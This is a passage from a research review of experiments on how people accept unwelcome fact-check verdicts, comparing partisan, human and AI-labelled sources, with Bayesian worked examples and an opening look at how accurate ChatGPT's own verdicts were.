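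Participants may also give the answer they think the researchers want. Someone who has just read that a claim is false can guess the expected reply when asked whether it's true, even without believing the correction. This would make people look more open to unwelcome verdicts than they are. The Trump experiments are somewhat reassuring, because participants who only wanted to please might also have rated Trump lower, although it was less obvious there what the researchers hoped to hear. Expressive responding, in which a partisan privately accepts a correction but refuses to admit it in a survey, would have the opposite effect.

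Labels can also affect how people judge unlabelled posts. The Olympics study cites work by Pennycook and others, who found that when some false headlines have a warning, people think the unlabelled ones are more accurate. Marking true headlines as verified solved the problem. A study that reports only the drop in belief for labelled posts will miss the effect on unlabelled ones.

Perhaps the most serious limit of these studies is that the researchers showed people the corrections. Walter and colleagues found that effects shrank towards zero as studies more closely resembled how people come across fact-checks in ordinary life. In *Outlet- and Topic-Level Selective Avoidance Limit the Reach of Content*, Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues combined national surveys with records of people's online activity around the 2020 and 2022 US elections. They found that most Trump supporters came across little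 content about election fraud, whether it supported or challenged the myth of a stolen election. Yet in another version of the paper, Lavigne and colleagues report that Trump supporters changed their views about fraud claims when randomly assigned to see fact-checks.

The main obstacle for these voters seems to have been that fact-checks didn't reach them. People who ask a chatbot about a claim don't face that obstacle, because they get the verdict in reply. But they aren't a random sample of the public. Some already doubt the claim, and others may be looking for support for an argument, so the responses of survey participants who never asked for a fact-check are only a rough guide to how people who ask will respond.

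## Who delivers the verdict, and whether rejecting it can be rational

Martel and Rand found that fact-checkers' warnings had less effect on people who distrusted fact-checkers, but they couldn't randomly assign distrust. Other researchers have randomly assigned the source. If two randomly assigned groups read the same correction, attributed to a Democrat for one group and a Republican for the other, any systematic difference in their beliefs must come from the label. Explaining why the label matters is harder, since people may discount a source out of party loyalty or because they have good reason to think it unreliable.

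### A Republican who debunked a rumour about Democrats

*Rumors and Health Care Reform* (Berinsky, 2015) studied the rumour that Obama's health care law would require elderly patients to discuss "end of life" options, including euthanasia, with government officials. Sarah Palin, the 2008 Republican vice-presidential candidate, had called these officials a "death panel". In May 2010, Berinsky randomly assigned American adults to read no story, a story with only the rumour, or one of three stories that also corrected it.

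All three corrections described what the law provided, with supporting quotes from the American Medical Association and an association of retired people. One contained only this. Another added a denial by the Republican senator John Isakson, and the third added one by the Democratic congressman Earl Blumenauer. Both men had helped draft the provision. The table shows how many of the people who passed two attention checks rejected the rumour outright.

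| Story | Rejected the rumour at once | Rejected it a week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 57% |
| Rumour only | 46% | 43% |
| Rumour and non-partisan correction | 60% | 51% |
| The same, plus a Democrat's denial | 60% | 53% |
| The same, plus a Republican's denial | 69% | 58% |

(The second column covers only the people who took part again.)

The Republican's denial worked best, among Democrats as well as Republicans, although these groups were small. If people simply followed their own party, Democrats should have found Blumenauer, the Democrat, more convincing. The wording probably doesn't explain the difference, since people in a later survey thought the two quotes were equally strong denials, regardless of who was said to have made them.

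*Rumors and Health Care Reform* explains the result with a model by the political scientist Randall Calvert, in which biased advisers are especially informative when they go against their bias. Suppose a reader thinks the rumour is as likely to be true as false. The reader expects a Democratic politician to deny it 95% of the time if it is false and 80% of the time if it is true, because Democrats want to protect the law. A denial from this politician lowers the reader's belief only from 50% to 46%. A Republican might deny the rumour just 30% of the time if it is false, but almost never, say 2% of the time, if it is true. A Republican's denial would therefore lower the same reader's belief to 6%. (These percentages are invented.)

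The evidence for this is weaker than the theory. If the politician's party made no difference, a gap at least this large between the two denials would appear about 15% of the time. In the full sample, which included inattentive people, 58% rejected the rumour after the Republican's denial and 54% after the Democrat's. A week later, the differences between all five groups were no longer statistically significant.

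### Party labels that made little difference

In *Processing political misinformation* (2017), Swire, Berinsky and colleagues describe showing 1,776 people true and false statements that Trump had made, with or without his name, in November 2015. Republicans who supported Trump believed both the true and the false statements more when they saw his name, and Democrats believed both less. All groups then changed their beliefs substantially after reading non-partisan explanations of which statements were true, but partly reverted within a week.

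In a second experiment, with 960 people, Swire and colleagues began the same explanation with "According to Democrats", "According to Republicans" or "According to a non-partisan fact-checking website". The Republican label lowered belief in Trump's false statements slightly more than the other labels did, mainly among the 100 Republicans who did not support him. For Democrats and for Trump's supporters, the label made no detectable difference.

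Swire and colleagues suggest that the statements may not have touched the Republican Party's core values closely enough to make a Republican correction surprising. Trump also divided his own party at the time, so readers may have expected some Republicans to contradict him. And an unnamed group of "Republicans" is less striking than a named senator.

Both experiments used politicians or parties, who have an obvious stake in the answer. *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2025) tested openly partisan fact-checkers. Some of its 216 participants read about a liberal-leaning "Blue Fact-Checker" that often labelled conservative politicians' statements false, others read about a conservative "Red Fact-Checker" that did the opposite, and a third group saw no fact-checker. Everyone then rated the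 accuracy of the same twelve headlines from 1 to 7. The warnings on the six fake headlines were identical apart from the fact-checker's name and colour.

| Average rating of fake headlines | No fact-checker | Fact-checker from own side | Fact-checker from other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline suits participant's politics | 4.24 | 2.64 | 2.81 |
| Headline goes against them | 2.38 | 2.05 | 1.81 |

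A warning is an uncongenial verdict when the headline suits the participant's politics. These warnings lowered ratings by 1.4 to 1.6 points, compared with 0.3 to 0.6 for congenial ones. People had more room to lower their ratings of headlines they liked, but uncongenial warnings also produced a slightly larger share of the possible drop (44–49%, compared with 24–41%). These figures therefore show no selective acceptance of congenial verdicts.

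The fact-checker's side also mattered surprisingly little for uncongenial verdicts. Participants had just read that the opposing fact-checker often called their own politicians' statements false, yet its warnings worked about as well as those from their own side, possibly because each warning came with an explanation that let participants judge the correction for themselves. But each group had only 68 to 76 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

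One result resembles Berinsky's. Conservatives rated fake pro-liberal headlines 2.45 on average without a fact-checker and 1.73 when the liberal fact-checker had debunked them. The conservative fact-checker had no significant effect on these headlines. Liberals showed a similar but weaker pattern that was not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues advise caution because these comparisons rest on groups of 30 to 38 people.

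A claim's content may matter more than its source. In *The Role of Source, Headline and Expressive Responding in Political News Evaluation*, Jakesch, Koren and colleagues randomly paired news claims with sources in an experiment with 400 people. The source had a comparatively weak effect, and differences between people came mostly from whether the claim suited their politics. Financial incentives also revealed some expressive responding, particularly on the right.

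### How far a fair-minded user should move

Discounting a source can be reasonable. Under Bayes' rule, how far people should change their minds depends on what they already believe about the claim and the source.

Take the Democratic voter who is 80% sure that the claim about insurance premiums is true, and hears from a chatbot that it is false. Let *a* be the chance that the chatbot would say "false" if the claim were true, and *b* the chance that it would say "false" if the claim were false. After the verdict, the voter's belief in the claim should be:

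0.8*a* / (0.8*a* + 0.2*b*)

If the voter thinks the chatbot is right 90% of the time, *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.9. The formula gives 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), so belief falls from 80% to 31%.

Now suppose the voter suspects the chatbot of bias against Democrats, and thinks it would call a claim like this false 60% of the time even if the claim were true. Then *a* is 0.6 and *b* is still 0.9. The formula gives 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.18), so belief falls only to 73%. The voter has followed the rule just as faithfully as before, and may look stubborn only because they trust the chatbot less.

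A suspicious voter should also respond more strongly to good news. Suppose the voter expects the same chatbot to say "true" for 40% of true claims and 10% of false ones. A "true" verdict then raises belief by 14 points, to 94%, while the unwelcome verdict lowers it by 7. The voter shows selective acceptance, with S at +7, even without wanting the claim to be true. As with the Republican senator, a source that seems hostile to Democrats is more believable when it helps them.

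Suspicion can justify ignoring a verdict, but it rarely justifies a backfire, where the voter believes the claim more after the chatbot calls it false. That would be rational only if *a* were larger than *b*, meaning the voter thinks the chatbot is more likely to call the claim false when it is true than when it is false. This is a much stranger belief than thinking the chatbot is biased.

A voter can follow Bayes' rule and still start from an unfair suspicion of the chatbot. The voter may have learned from experience that the chatbot is unreliable, or may have accepted a flimsy accusation because it was convenient. In the second case, motivated reasoning produced the distrust before the verdict arrived, and an experiment that takes the distrust as given will miss it.

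### Why an agreeing source looks better

So far the voter's opinion of the chatbot has been fixed, but people also judge a chatbot by its answers. Suppose the voter thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90% of the time, or no better than a coin toss.

Since the voter is 80% sure of the claim, they expect a good chatbot to say "false" 26% of the time (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9). A coin toss would come up "false" 50% of the time. Hearing "false" therefore lowers the chance that the chatbot is good to 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.50), or 34%. Hearing "true" raises it to 60%, because a good chatbot would say "true" 74% of the time.

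| | Before the verdict | After "true" | After "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the chatbot is good | 50% | 60% | 34% |
| Belief in the claim | 80% | 90% | 63% |

So a user with no partisan motive will still rate a chatbot higher when it agrees with them. Yet the voter's belief moves 17 points toward the unwelcome verdict and only 10 toward the welcome one. People can give low ratings and still accept a verdict, as the coffee drinkers in Kunda's experiment did.

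The effect builds up with repeated use. If the chatbot disagrees with the voter on three unrelated claims, each of which the voter was 80% sure of, the chance that it is good falls to 12%. If it then called a fourth such claim false, the voter's belief in that claim would fall only from 80% to 77%. Had the chatbot agreed with the voter on the first three, the same verdict would lower that belief to 49%.

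Judging a source by whether it agrees with existing beliefs works well for people whose beliefs are mostly right, because a source that keeps contradicting them is probably unreliable. But people whose beliefs are mostly wrong can follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still lose trust in an accurate source, because it keeps contradicting them.

### Slanted news from outlets that want to look reliable

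*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) presents an economic model of why news outlets slant their reports toward their customers' beliefs. Consumers in the model don't know how good an outlet is, so they think better of it when its reports fit what they already expected. This gives outlets a reason to slant their reports, and they may do so even when it makes everyone worse off, including themselves.

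With the numbers above, an outlet that correctly reports that the premium claim is false would leave readers thinking there is a 34% chance that it is good. If it wrongly reported that the claim is true, they would say 60%. As Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle* explains, an outlet that worries about its reputation will hesitate to report evidence against its audience's views, even if it believes the evidence. (The arithmetic here is simpler than the full problem, because readers who expect slant should also be less impressed by agreement.)

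The incentive changes if readers later find out the truth. Once they know the claim was false, the chance that the outlet is good becomes 64% if it said "false" and 17% if it said "true". Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore predict less bias when consumers get independent evidence of what happened. For many political claims, they get little such evidence. A weather forecaster's mistakes are obvious by the next day, but few voters ever check a claim against fifty years of insurance premiums.

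The two economists also studied real newspapers in *What Drives Media Slant?* (2006). They found that American readers preferred news slanted toward their own ideology, and that newspapers responded strongly to this preference. Readers' preferences accounted for about 20% of the variation in slant, and the owner's identity for far less. These findings are consistent with the reputation model, but also with readers simply enjoying hearing that they were right. A company that trains a chatbot on its users' ratings has a similar incentive to please them, whatever their reasons for preferring agreement.

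### Can experiments separate motives from prior beliefs?

The same difficulty runs through much of the research on motivated reasoning. *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (Druckman and McGrath, 2019) reviews studies of why American liberals and conservatives disagree about the causes of climate change. A popular explanation is that people reject information that contradicts their beliefs. Druckman and McGrath argue that the evidence fits equally well with another explanation, that people want to be accurate but disagree about which evidence is credible. A conservative who distrusts climate scientists and a liberal who trusts them could both be trying to get the right answer.

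Tappin and colleagues make a more technical version of this argument against experiments that switch a study's conclusion or the party that endorses a message. To attribute the result to a political motive, the experimenter must assume excludability, meaning that the switch affects the participant's reasoning only through that motive.

The suspicious voter shows why a party cue can violate it. If an experimenter changes the label on a verdict from "non-partisan" to "Republican", the voter may raise *a* from 0.1 to 0.6. The voter's belief should then fall to 73% instead of 31%, whatever the voter wants to be true. The experimenter would see a large effect and could easily mistake it for party loyalty. Swire and colleagues acknowledge that, in their own results, Democrats' lower belief in statements with Trump's name on them could be bias or a sensible response to how often he had been wrong.

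Switching a study's conclusion has a similar effect. A student who is confident that the death penalty deters murder has grounds to suspect a mistake in a study that finds the opposite, just as a physicist would suspect faulty equipment if a ball fell upwards. Asking people about their prior beliefs only partly helps, because people with the same belief in a claim can disagree about the source.

These objections show that the usual experiments would give much the same results whether or not motives mattered, so motives may still be important. Better evidence would have to come from a situation in which a Bayesian should not react at all.

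### An experiment with nothing to learn

Thaler (2024), in *The Fake News Effect*, created one. Participants learned, for example, that the United States had 54 murders per million people in 2008, and then estimated the figure for 2016, at the end of Obama's presidency. They chose a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low, and accuracy improved their chance of a $10 bonus.

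Each participant then got a message that the answer was greater or less than their guess. The message came from either True News, which was always right, or Fake News, which was always wrong. Participants did not know which, and had to estimate the chance that it was True News. Accurate estimates also improved their chance of the bonus.

Suppose someone guesses 50 and reads that the answer is greater. They believe there is a 50% chance that this is true. True News would therefore send this message half the time, and so would Fake News, which sends it whenever the answer is lower. So neither "greater" nor "less" is evidence about which source sent it, and a Bayesian should trust both messages equally, however strong their views on crime. But a Republican who wants to believe that crime got worse under Obama might find "greater" more trustworthy.

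In June 2018, Thaler ran the experiment online with about 1,000 Americans. On nine political topics, including immigration, gun laws and climate change, participants rated messages that favoured their party as 9.1 percentage points more likely to come from True News than messages that went against it. The gap was statistically significant on eight of the nine topics, and it was larger among stronger partisans. Compared with messages on neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, participants trusted favourable messages about four points more and unfavourable ones about five points less.

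They also trusted false messages six points more than true ones on the political topics. Thaler's explanation is that people's initial guesses already lean toward what they want to believe, so a true message moves them back toward the right answer, while a false one moves them further from it.

The half of participants who could revise their guesses were more likely to follow a message that favoured their party, and differences in trust accounted for this. The result makes it less likely that people were only expressing party loyalty when they rated the messages, because someone who had already expressed it in their first guess would have no reason to shift further in the same direction.

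The design depends on people's guesses being their true medians. Thaler found similar results among those whose range of plausible answers was symmetrical around their guess, so confusion about medians probably doesn't explain them. It is harder to rule out that people's first guesses were less partisan than their considered opinions and that the second screen made them think again, which could lead them to honestly favour messages that suited their party. They spent almost the same time on favourable and unfavourable messages (14.6 and 14.8 seconds), which is some evidence against this but not conclusive. The main findings held up in a preregistered replication a year later.

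This is strong evidence that political motives affect whom people trust, even with money at stake, but it doesn't show that motives explain most of the disagreement found in other experiments. In the chatbot example, Bayesian reasoning alone produced a 26-point gap between an agreeing and a disagreeing source. The example's numbers are invented, but it shows that prior beliefs could easily have a larger effect than the nine points from political motives.

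The effect could also be larger or smaller outside the experiment. True News and Fake News had no reputation and gave no reasons, so participants had almost nothing except their wishes on which to base a judgment. A chatbot that cites good evidence might reduce wishful thinking, as Kunda's theory implies, or it might give users more to dispute.

### What the two explanations predict for AI

Both explanations predict that users will rate a chatbot lower after it contradicts them, so a lower rating alone does little to show which is right. A better test would compare two beliefs that a user holds equally firmly. For example, a Democrat might be 80% sure of the premium claim and 80% sure that the Danube is longer than the Rhine, and think a chatbot equally reliable on both subjects. If only prior beliefs matter, the Democrat should lose the same amount of trust in the chatbot whichever claim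 it calls false. If motives matter too, the Democrat should lose more trust when it rejects the premium claim.

The explanations also differ on how much it matters whether users see the chatbot as neutral. For a Bayesian, it could matter a great deal, since the voter's belief fell to 31% when they thought the chatbot unbiased but only to 73% when they suspected it of bias. Someone who badly wants the claim to be true would lose only one excuse for rejecting the verdict. They could still decide that the chatbot had misread the question or used old data.

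If users are Bayesian, the effect of doubts about a chatbot's neutrality should depend on which side the verdict helps. Someone who hears that ChatGPT favours the left should discount its verdicts when they help Democrats, but find it more convincing when it calls a Democratic claim false. General hostility to the chatbot would instead make both kinds of verdict less effective.

Another way to tell the explanations apart would be to show users how often a chatbot had been right on political questions whose answers later became clear. Bayesian users with the same beliefs about a new claim should then come to trust the chatbot about equally, whichever party they support. If motives also play a part, some gap in trust between the parties should remain.

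Experiments in which people hear a single verdict could miss much of the effect of trust built through repeated use. Someone who has used a chatbot for months to fix spreadsheets and check recipes may have seen it be right hundreds of times before it first contradicts them about politics. If their trust carries over to political questions, they should accept the unwelcome verdict more readily than someone who first opens the chatbot to settle an argument.

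## Fact-checks labelled as coming from AI, 2019 to 2026

An unwelcome verdict should move a Bayesian user further if they think its source is unbiased. If people assume that machines are neutral, the label "AI" alone might make an unwelcome fact-check more persuasive. Researchers test this by giving everyone the same text and telling some people that AI produced it and others that humans did. The researchers usually write the text themselves, so these experiments measure people's assumptions about AI and can't show how people would respond to an AI's own answers.

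### Why a machine might look neutral

The idea goes back to Sundar and Nass (2001), who found that people rated news as more credible if they thought a computer had selected it than if they thought a journalist had. In 2008 Sundar made this part of a broader theory, the MAIN model, named after four features of digital media (modality, agency, interactivity and navigability). People can't check everything they read online, so they rely on cues. Wischnewski and Krämer (2022) explain in *Can AI Reduce Motivated Reasoning in News Consumption?* that when people see a sign that a machine is at work, they think of their general beliefs about machines, such as that machines are objective and have no ideology. They then apply those beliefs to the text in front of them.

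This only helps if people believe that machines are objective. Wischnewski and Krämer asked participants how far they agreed with four statements, such as that work done by a machine is unbiased. The average answer was 3.79 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly below the midpoint.

People can also have a negative machine heuristic, the belief that algorithms lack human judgement. *When an AI Says It Is False* (Liao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found in an experiment with 291 American adults that both beliefs predicted trust in fact-checkers. The negative belief was more likely to come to mind when the system compared a claim with evidence than when it looked for typical features of fake news. This is a problem for chatbots, which often justify their verdicts with evidence.

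Early studies of automated news found signs of both beliefs. In a 2018 study by the communication researcher T. Franklin Waddell, people trusted human journalists more than algorithms. *People Trust Human Journalists Over Algorithms*, from the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications, offers one explanation, which is that readers expect a machine to be unbiased and are then disappointed by the article. In a 2019 study by Waddell, news attributed to a human and a machine together got the best credibility ratings, according to the journalism site NewsLab. The machine's involvement made the news seem less biased, which raised its credibility, but also made the author seem less human, which lowered it.

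Cloudy, Banks and Bowman (2021) showed people a Facebook preview of a story about abortion. Those who thought AI had written it saw machines as more objective, and people who saw machines that way perceived less bias against their own side. But the preview was just a neutral headline, so partisans had little to object to.

*Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* (2025) describes two experiments from autumn 2022, in which 408 and 789 Americans read a full article with three arguments for gun regulation and three against. When the byline named an AI instead of a journalist, readers perceived less hostile bias, by 0.53 points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. A joint byline had no overall effect in either experiment. The AI byline made no difference to people who already had a positive view of AI, although the machine heuristic should affect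 them most.

### The same fact-check from four sources

Chung, Moon and Jones-Jang (2023) applied the idea to fact-checks in *AI as an Apolitical Referee*, an experiment with 645 Democrats and Republicans. According to the University of Florida summary *Using Alternative Sources to Decrease Partisan Biases in the Fact-Checking Process*, participants read a mock Facebook post with false information about one of the two parties, then a message saying that fact-checkers had found the post false. The researchers randomly attributed this message to human experts, AI, a crowd of users, or human experts working with AI. Participants then rated how accurate, trustworthy, unbiased and objective the message was.

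The false posts were about a party, so a fact-check was congenial if it cleared the participant's own party and uncongenial if it cleared the other one. When participants thought that human experts had written the fact-checks, they rated uncongenial ones as less credible than congenial ones. This partisan bias was significantly smaller when the label named AI or a crowd. The bias remained when the label named experts and AI together, although it was much smaller among people who strongly believed in AI's fairness. As with the joint byline on the gun article, adding a human seems to have cancelled most of the benefit of the AI label.

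The same three researchers found a similar pattern with fact-checks about COVID-19. In *How Can We Fight Partisan Biases in the COVID-19 Pandemic?*, Moon, Chung and Jones-Jang (2023) report that partisan bias in credibility ratings was smaller when the fact-check came from AI or a consensus of users than when it came from human experts.

*Fact-checking in the age of AI* (Moon and Kahlor, 2025) compared AI with human scientists as sources of fact-checks, and measured acceptance of the fact-check as well as its credibility. According to another University of Florida summary, *Don’t Believe Everything You Read Online*, participants read a false Twitter post in which a politician accused the other party of, for example, hiding the dangers of nuclear waste. Other posts were about climate change or COVID-19. A fact-check then refuted the post with evidence. Partisan bias was again weaker when the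 fact-check was labelled as coming from AI. Participants also put less trust in false stories that helped their own party after an AI had refuted them.

These three papers agree, but Won-Ki Moon is an author of all of them, so they are less convincing than three results from separate teams. They also rely mostly on credibility ratings, and Kunda's 1987 experiment with coffee drinkers showed that such ratings can be a poor measure of changes in belief. The two 2023 papers predate most people's experience of chatbots, so many participants were probably judging an idea of AI from the news or films. Someone who has since seen a chatbot invent a reference may react differently to the same label.

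### How a partisan gap can close

Less partisan bias doesn't have to mean that people accept unwelcome verdicts more readily. Suppose that a human fact-checker's welcome verdicts move people by 12 points and unwelcome ones by 8. An AI label could close this gap in different ways:

| | Welcome verdict | Unwelcome verdict | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human fact-checker | 12 | 8 | 4 | 10 |
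| AI, if unwelcome verdicts gain | 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| AI, if both change | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| AI, if welcome verdicts lose | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

In the last row, the AI eliminates selective acceptance only because it is less persuasive when it tells people they are right. People are no more willing to accept a verdict that they are wrong.

Wischnewski and Krämer found a similar pattern in 2022. They recruited 477 people to read a short article for or against gender-neutral language in Germany, attributed to either a journalist or a news algorithm, and compared the 394 who had an opinion on the issue. Readers who agreed with the article trusted it less if they thought an algorithm had written it, while those who disagreed trusted it about equally either way. The researchers had instead predicted that readers would trust unwelcome articles more if they thought an algorithm had written them.

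Readers without an opinion trusted the article about as much as readers who disagreed with it. Most of the bias was therefore extra trust from readers who agreed, and the AI label removed some of that extra trust.

Wischnewski and Krämer then ran a preregistered follow-up with 508 people and nearly the same materials, reported in *Does Polarizing News Become Less Polarizing When Written by an AI?* This time, the machine label made no significant difference to the bias. On a seven-point scale, people who agreed with the article rated its credibility 5.21 on average with the machine label and 5.28 with the human one, while people who disagreed rated it 4.21 and 3.97. The gap was a little smaller with the machine label, mostly because ratings of unwelcome articles were higher, but chance could easily explain that. An extra analysis that accounted for the strength of people's opinions did find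 that the machine label reduced credibility as agreement increased, but it is weaker evidence than the main result because the researchers had not planned it in advance.

The average ratings in *AI as an Apolitical Referee* give a rough idea of how the gap closed there. Participants gave the fact-check 3.89 for credibility when it came from AI and 3.86 when it came from human experts. If about half of each group read a congenial fact-check, a smaller gap with almost the same average means that ratings of uncongenial fact-checks went up by about as much as ratings of congenial ones went down. The average for the crowd was only 3.66, so its gap probably closed mainly because people thought less of congenial fact-checks. For example, if both labels had narrowed the gap by 0.4 points, uncongenial ratings would have risen by 0.23 with the AI label and stayed the same with the crowd label. (The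 0.4 is invented, and the difference between the crowd and the experts was not statistically significant.)

There is some evidence that an AI label makes unwelcome fact-checks more credible, and Moon and Kahlor's results are consistent with this. But the gain is probably smaller than the reduction in bias suggests.

### Who responds to an AI's warning

Other studies have measured how people judge or respond to a false post after seeing a warning. In May 2023, Horne (2024), in *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, showed 2,049 American users of Facebook and Twitter eight posts, four of them false. The false posts carried either no warning or one from AI, fact-checkers, other users or the platform itself. Every kind of warning reduced trust in the false posts. AI warnings reduced it most, but the differences between sources were small and were not statistically significant after correction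 for multiple comparisons.

The difference was clearer among people with little trust in news organisations. For them, AI warnings had an effect of *d* = 0.47, compared with 0.21 for warnings from fact-checkers and 0.20 for those from other users. The platform's warnings had no significant effect. Among people who trusted the news, AI warnings were no more effective than the others.

*AI Agency in Fact‐Checking* (Lan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 506 people. Those prone to conspiracy theories could be more willing to act against false news, for instance by warning others, when the fact-checker was an AI, because they saw the AI as objective. This fits the idea that AI benefits from not being a journalist or an expert.

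If people reject fact-checks because they distrust human fact-checkers, AI labels should do well with American conservatives. *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation* (Hegemann) tested this on 1,450 Republicans in September 2025. On a realistic imitation of Facebook, participants saw 17 posts endorsing statements by Donald Trump, 12 of them false, and could like, share or comment on each post. Labels from fact-checkers, other users or AI appeared on randomly chosen posts.

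Among the 1,209 people who engaged with at least one post, engagement with unlabelled false posts was 57.5%. AI labels lowered it by 2.3 percentage points, labels from other users by 2.1, and labels from fact-checkers by a statistically insignificant 1.0. The difference between AI and fact-checker labels was significant, and remained so when Hegemann included all participants or weighted the sample to resemble Republicans in general. But with all participants included, fact-checker labels also lowered engagement significantly, by 1.5 points, so it would be wrong to conclude that Republicans ignore fact-checkers.

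Every label on a false post gave an unwelcome verdict, so this is one of the more relevant experiments. But the effects are tiny, since a drop of 2.3 points from 57.5% is a 4% reduction, whereas warnings in Martel and Rand's experiments reduced willingness to share false headlines by about 25%. Engagement is also an ambiguous outcome, because people can comment on a post to say it is wrong, or scroll past it and still believe it.

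*Understanding Effects of Algorithmic vs. Community Label on Perceived Accuracy* (Jia, Boltz and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on COVID-19 posts with 1,677 people. When conservatives read false conservative posts, labels from an algorithm reduced perceived accuracy more than labels from the community did. Liberals responded to all the labels.

*AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives*, from the University of Colorado's Leeds School of Business, describes two experiments by Guohou Shan, Jason Thatcher and Sunil Wattal. They showed 370 social media users in the United States and Britain true and false posts about issues such as immigration, vaccines and taxes. AI fact-checks generally reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives reacted about the same to both and often cared more about the reputation of the outlet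 that published the story. Thatcher suggests that conservatives trust humans because humans are familiar and predictable.

People may also think less of a fact-check because an AI produced it. *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI* (Zhang, Fang and Pan, 2026) reports an experiment with 480 people in which the AI label triggered the machine heuristic, but people still rated AI fact-checks as lower in quality than human ones. They gave higher quality ratings to fact-checks by humans and AI together. In *AI as an Apolitical Referee*, that combination had failed to reduce partisan bias. People may therefore find a fact-check most competent under one label but most neutral under another.

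### AI against the news people already like

A neutral AI source is of little use if people would rather not read it. In *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025) asked 2,011 Americans to choose one news post from each pair they were shown. They used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features at once to estimate each one's effect on people's choices. The posts were attributed to Fox News, MSNBC, CBS News or an invented outlet called "AI News", which supposedly published stories without human involvement. Half the participants chose the post they found more trustworthy, and the other half chose the one they would rather read.

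| Source of the post | Chosen as more trustworthy | Chosen to read |
|---|---|---|
| Outlet on participant's side | 64% | 58% |
| "AI News" | 41% | 45% |
| Outlet on the other side | 40% | 42% |

On this evidence, people treat AI more like an opposing source than a neutral one. Even participants who generally trusted AI rated "AI News" no higher than outlets on the other side.

Unfamiliarity with the outlet can't be the whole explanation, because Zoizner and colleagues also varied the author separately from the outlet. People were 11 percentage points less likely to find a post trustworthy if it named an AI author instead of a human one.

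However, choosing news is different from judging a fact-check. A reader may want a journalist to investigate a story but be happy for a machine to check a number in it. People who ask a chatbot about a claim have also already chosen their source, so the low figures for "AI News" are better evidence of who will seek an AI's verdict than of how those people will respond to it.

### Do country, topic, outcome or year explain the disagreement?

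The studies differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to say why their results conflict:

| Study | Participants | Outcome | AI compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horne | US social media users, 2023 | Trust in false posts | Similar overall, better among people who distrust the news |
| Leeds School of Business | US and British social media users, 2020 and 2022 news | Belief in false posts | Better, mainly among progressives |
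| Hegemann | US Republicans, 2025 | Engagement with false posts | Slightly better than fact-checkers |
| Zhang and colleagues | 480 people, published 2026 | Quality of the fact-check | Worse |
| Zoizner and colleagues | US adults, published 2025 | Choice of news | Worse than like-minded outlets, same as opposing ones |

Country doesn't explain much of the variation in results. Most of the conflicting results come from the United States, and Wischnewski and Krämer got different results from two experiments about the same German controversy. Those two experiments used practically the same articles, which also counts against topic as the main explanation. In Zoizner and colleagues' experiment, the ranking of AI and partisan outlets was similar across highly polarised issues (abortion and immigration) and less polarised ones (infrastructure and veterans).

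The results depend on which outcome is measured. Horne asked the same people about trust and sharing, and the two answers were only weakly related (a correlation of 0.3). AI warnings reduced trust in false posts by 0.16 on a scale from −1 to 1, and fact-checkers' warnings reduced it by 0.13. For sharing, the reductions were almost equal, at about 0.07 each, so an experiment that measured only sharing would have shown no advantage for AI. But the choice of outcome can't by itself explain why Hegemann's result differs from the Colorado one, because it isn't obvious why an AI label would affect conservatives' clicks but not their beliefs.

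Studies may have reached different results because people have become more familiar with AI over time, but the evidence is mixed. In a 2020 study by Yaqub and others, AI labels made Republicans more likely to share false news, which is why Hegemann expected AI to do worse than fact-checkers. Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, points out that many people have since started using generative AI in everyday life. The Colorado experiments also fit this explanation, since they used news from 2020 and 2022. Jia and colleagues' results fit it less well, because conservatives in their experiment responded to algorithmic labels before ChatGPT existed. Zhang and colleagues' participants still rated AI fact-checks poorly in a study published in 2026. Only repeating the same experiment over several years could show whether familiarity changed people's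 reactions.

A better explanation may be that people compare AI with journalists and fact-checkers, and only those who distrust the humans have a reason to prefer the machine. This would account for Horne's results and for Hegemann's, since most Republicans think fact-checkers favour one side. It would also explain why "AI News" did so much worse than outlets people already liked. The Colorado result is the main exception, but it rests on differences between political groups within a sample of 370, so it deserves less weight than the larger experiments. Horne's larger study found no significant difference by political leaning, but it included only 418 conservatives across five conditions, so it doesn't settle the matter.

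If this is right, the advantage depends on AI keeping a better reputation than its human rivals, and that reputation can change. In a nationally representative survey experiment, Calice, Bao and colleagues (*Polarized platforms?*, 2023) found that partisan cues affected how biased Americans thought news algorithms were.

People may also judge an AI by the sources it cites. In *Citation Choices in AI-Generated Fact-Checking*, Zhu, Cheng and Chen (2026) showed 682 Americans partisan fake news followed by an AI-generated verdict that cited a source from their own side, the other side or a third party. Participants' opinions of the verdict and the AI still depended on whether the fake news suited their politics. But the verdict corrected beliefs more effectively when it refuted a story that favoured the participant's side and cited a source from that side. The Republican senator's denial of the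 "death panel" rumour may have worked the same way.

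## Verdicts from working chatbots, 2023 to 2026

A working chatbot's verdicts are sometimes wrong or inconclusive, unlike the fact-checks that researchers write for labelling experiments. Researchers who test real chatbots therefore have to measure both whether users follow the verdicts and whether they are better off if they do.

The first large experiment used a chatbot that was poor at fact-checking. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, Matthew DeVerna and colleagues asked ChatGPT 3.5 about 40 political headlines, half of them true, and showed Americans its answers. ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false, but it called only three of the true ones true, called four false and was unsure about the other thirteen. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses the data, puts ChatGPT's accuracy at 52%, counting every unsure answer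 as a mistake.

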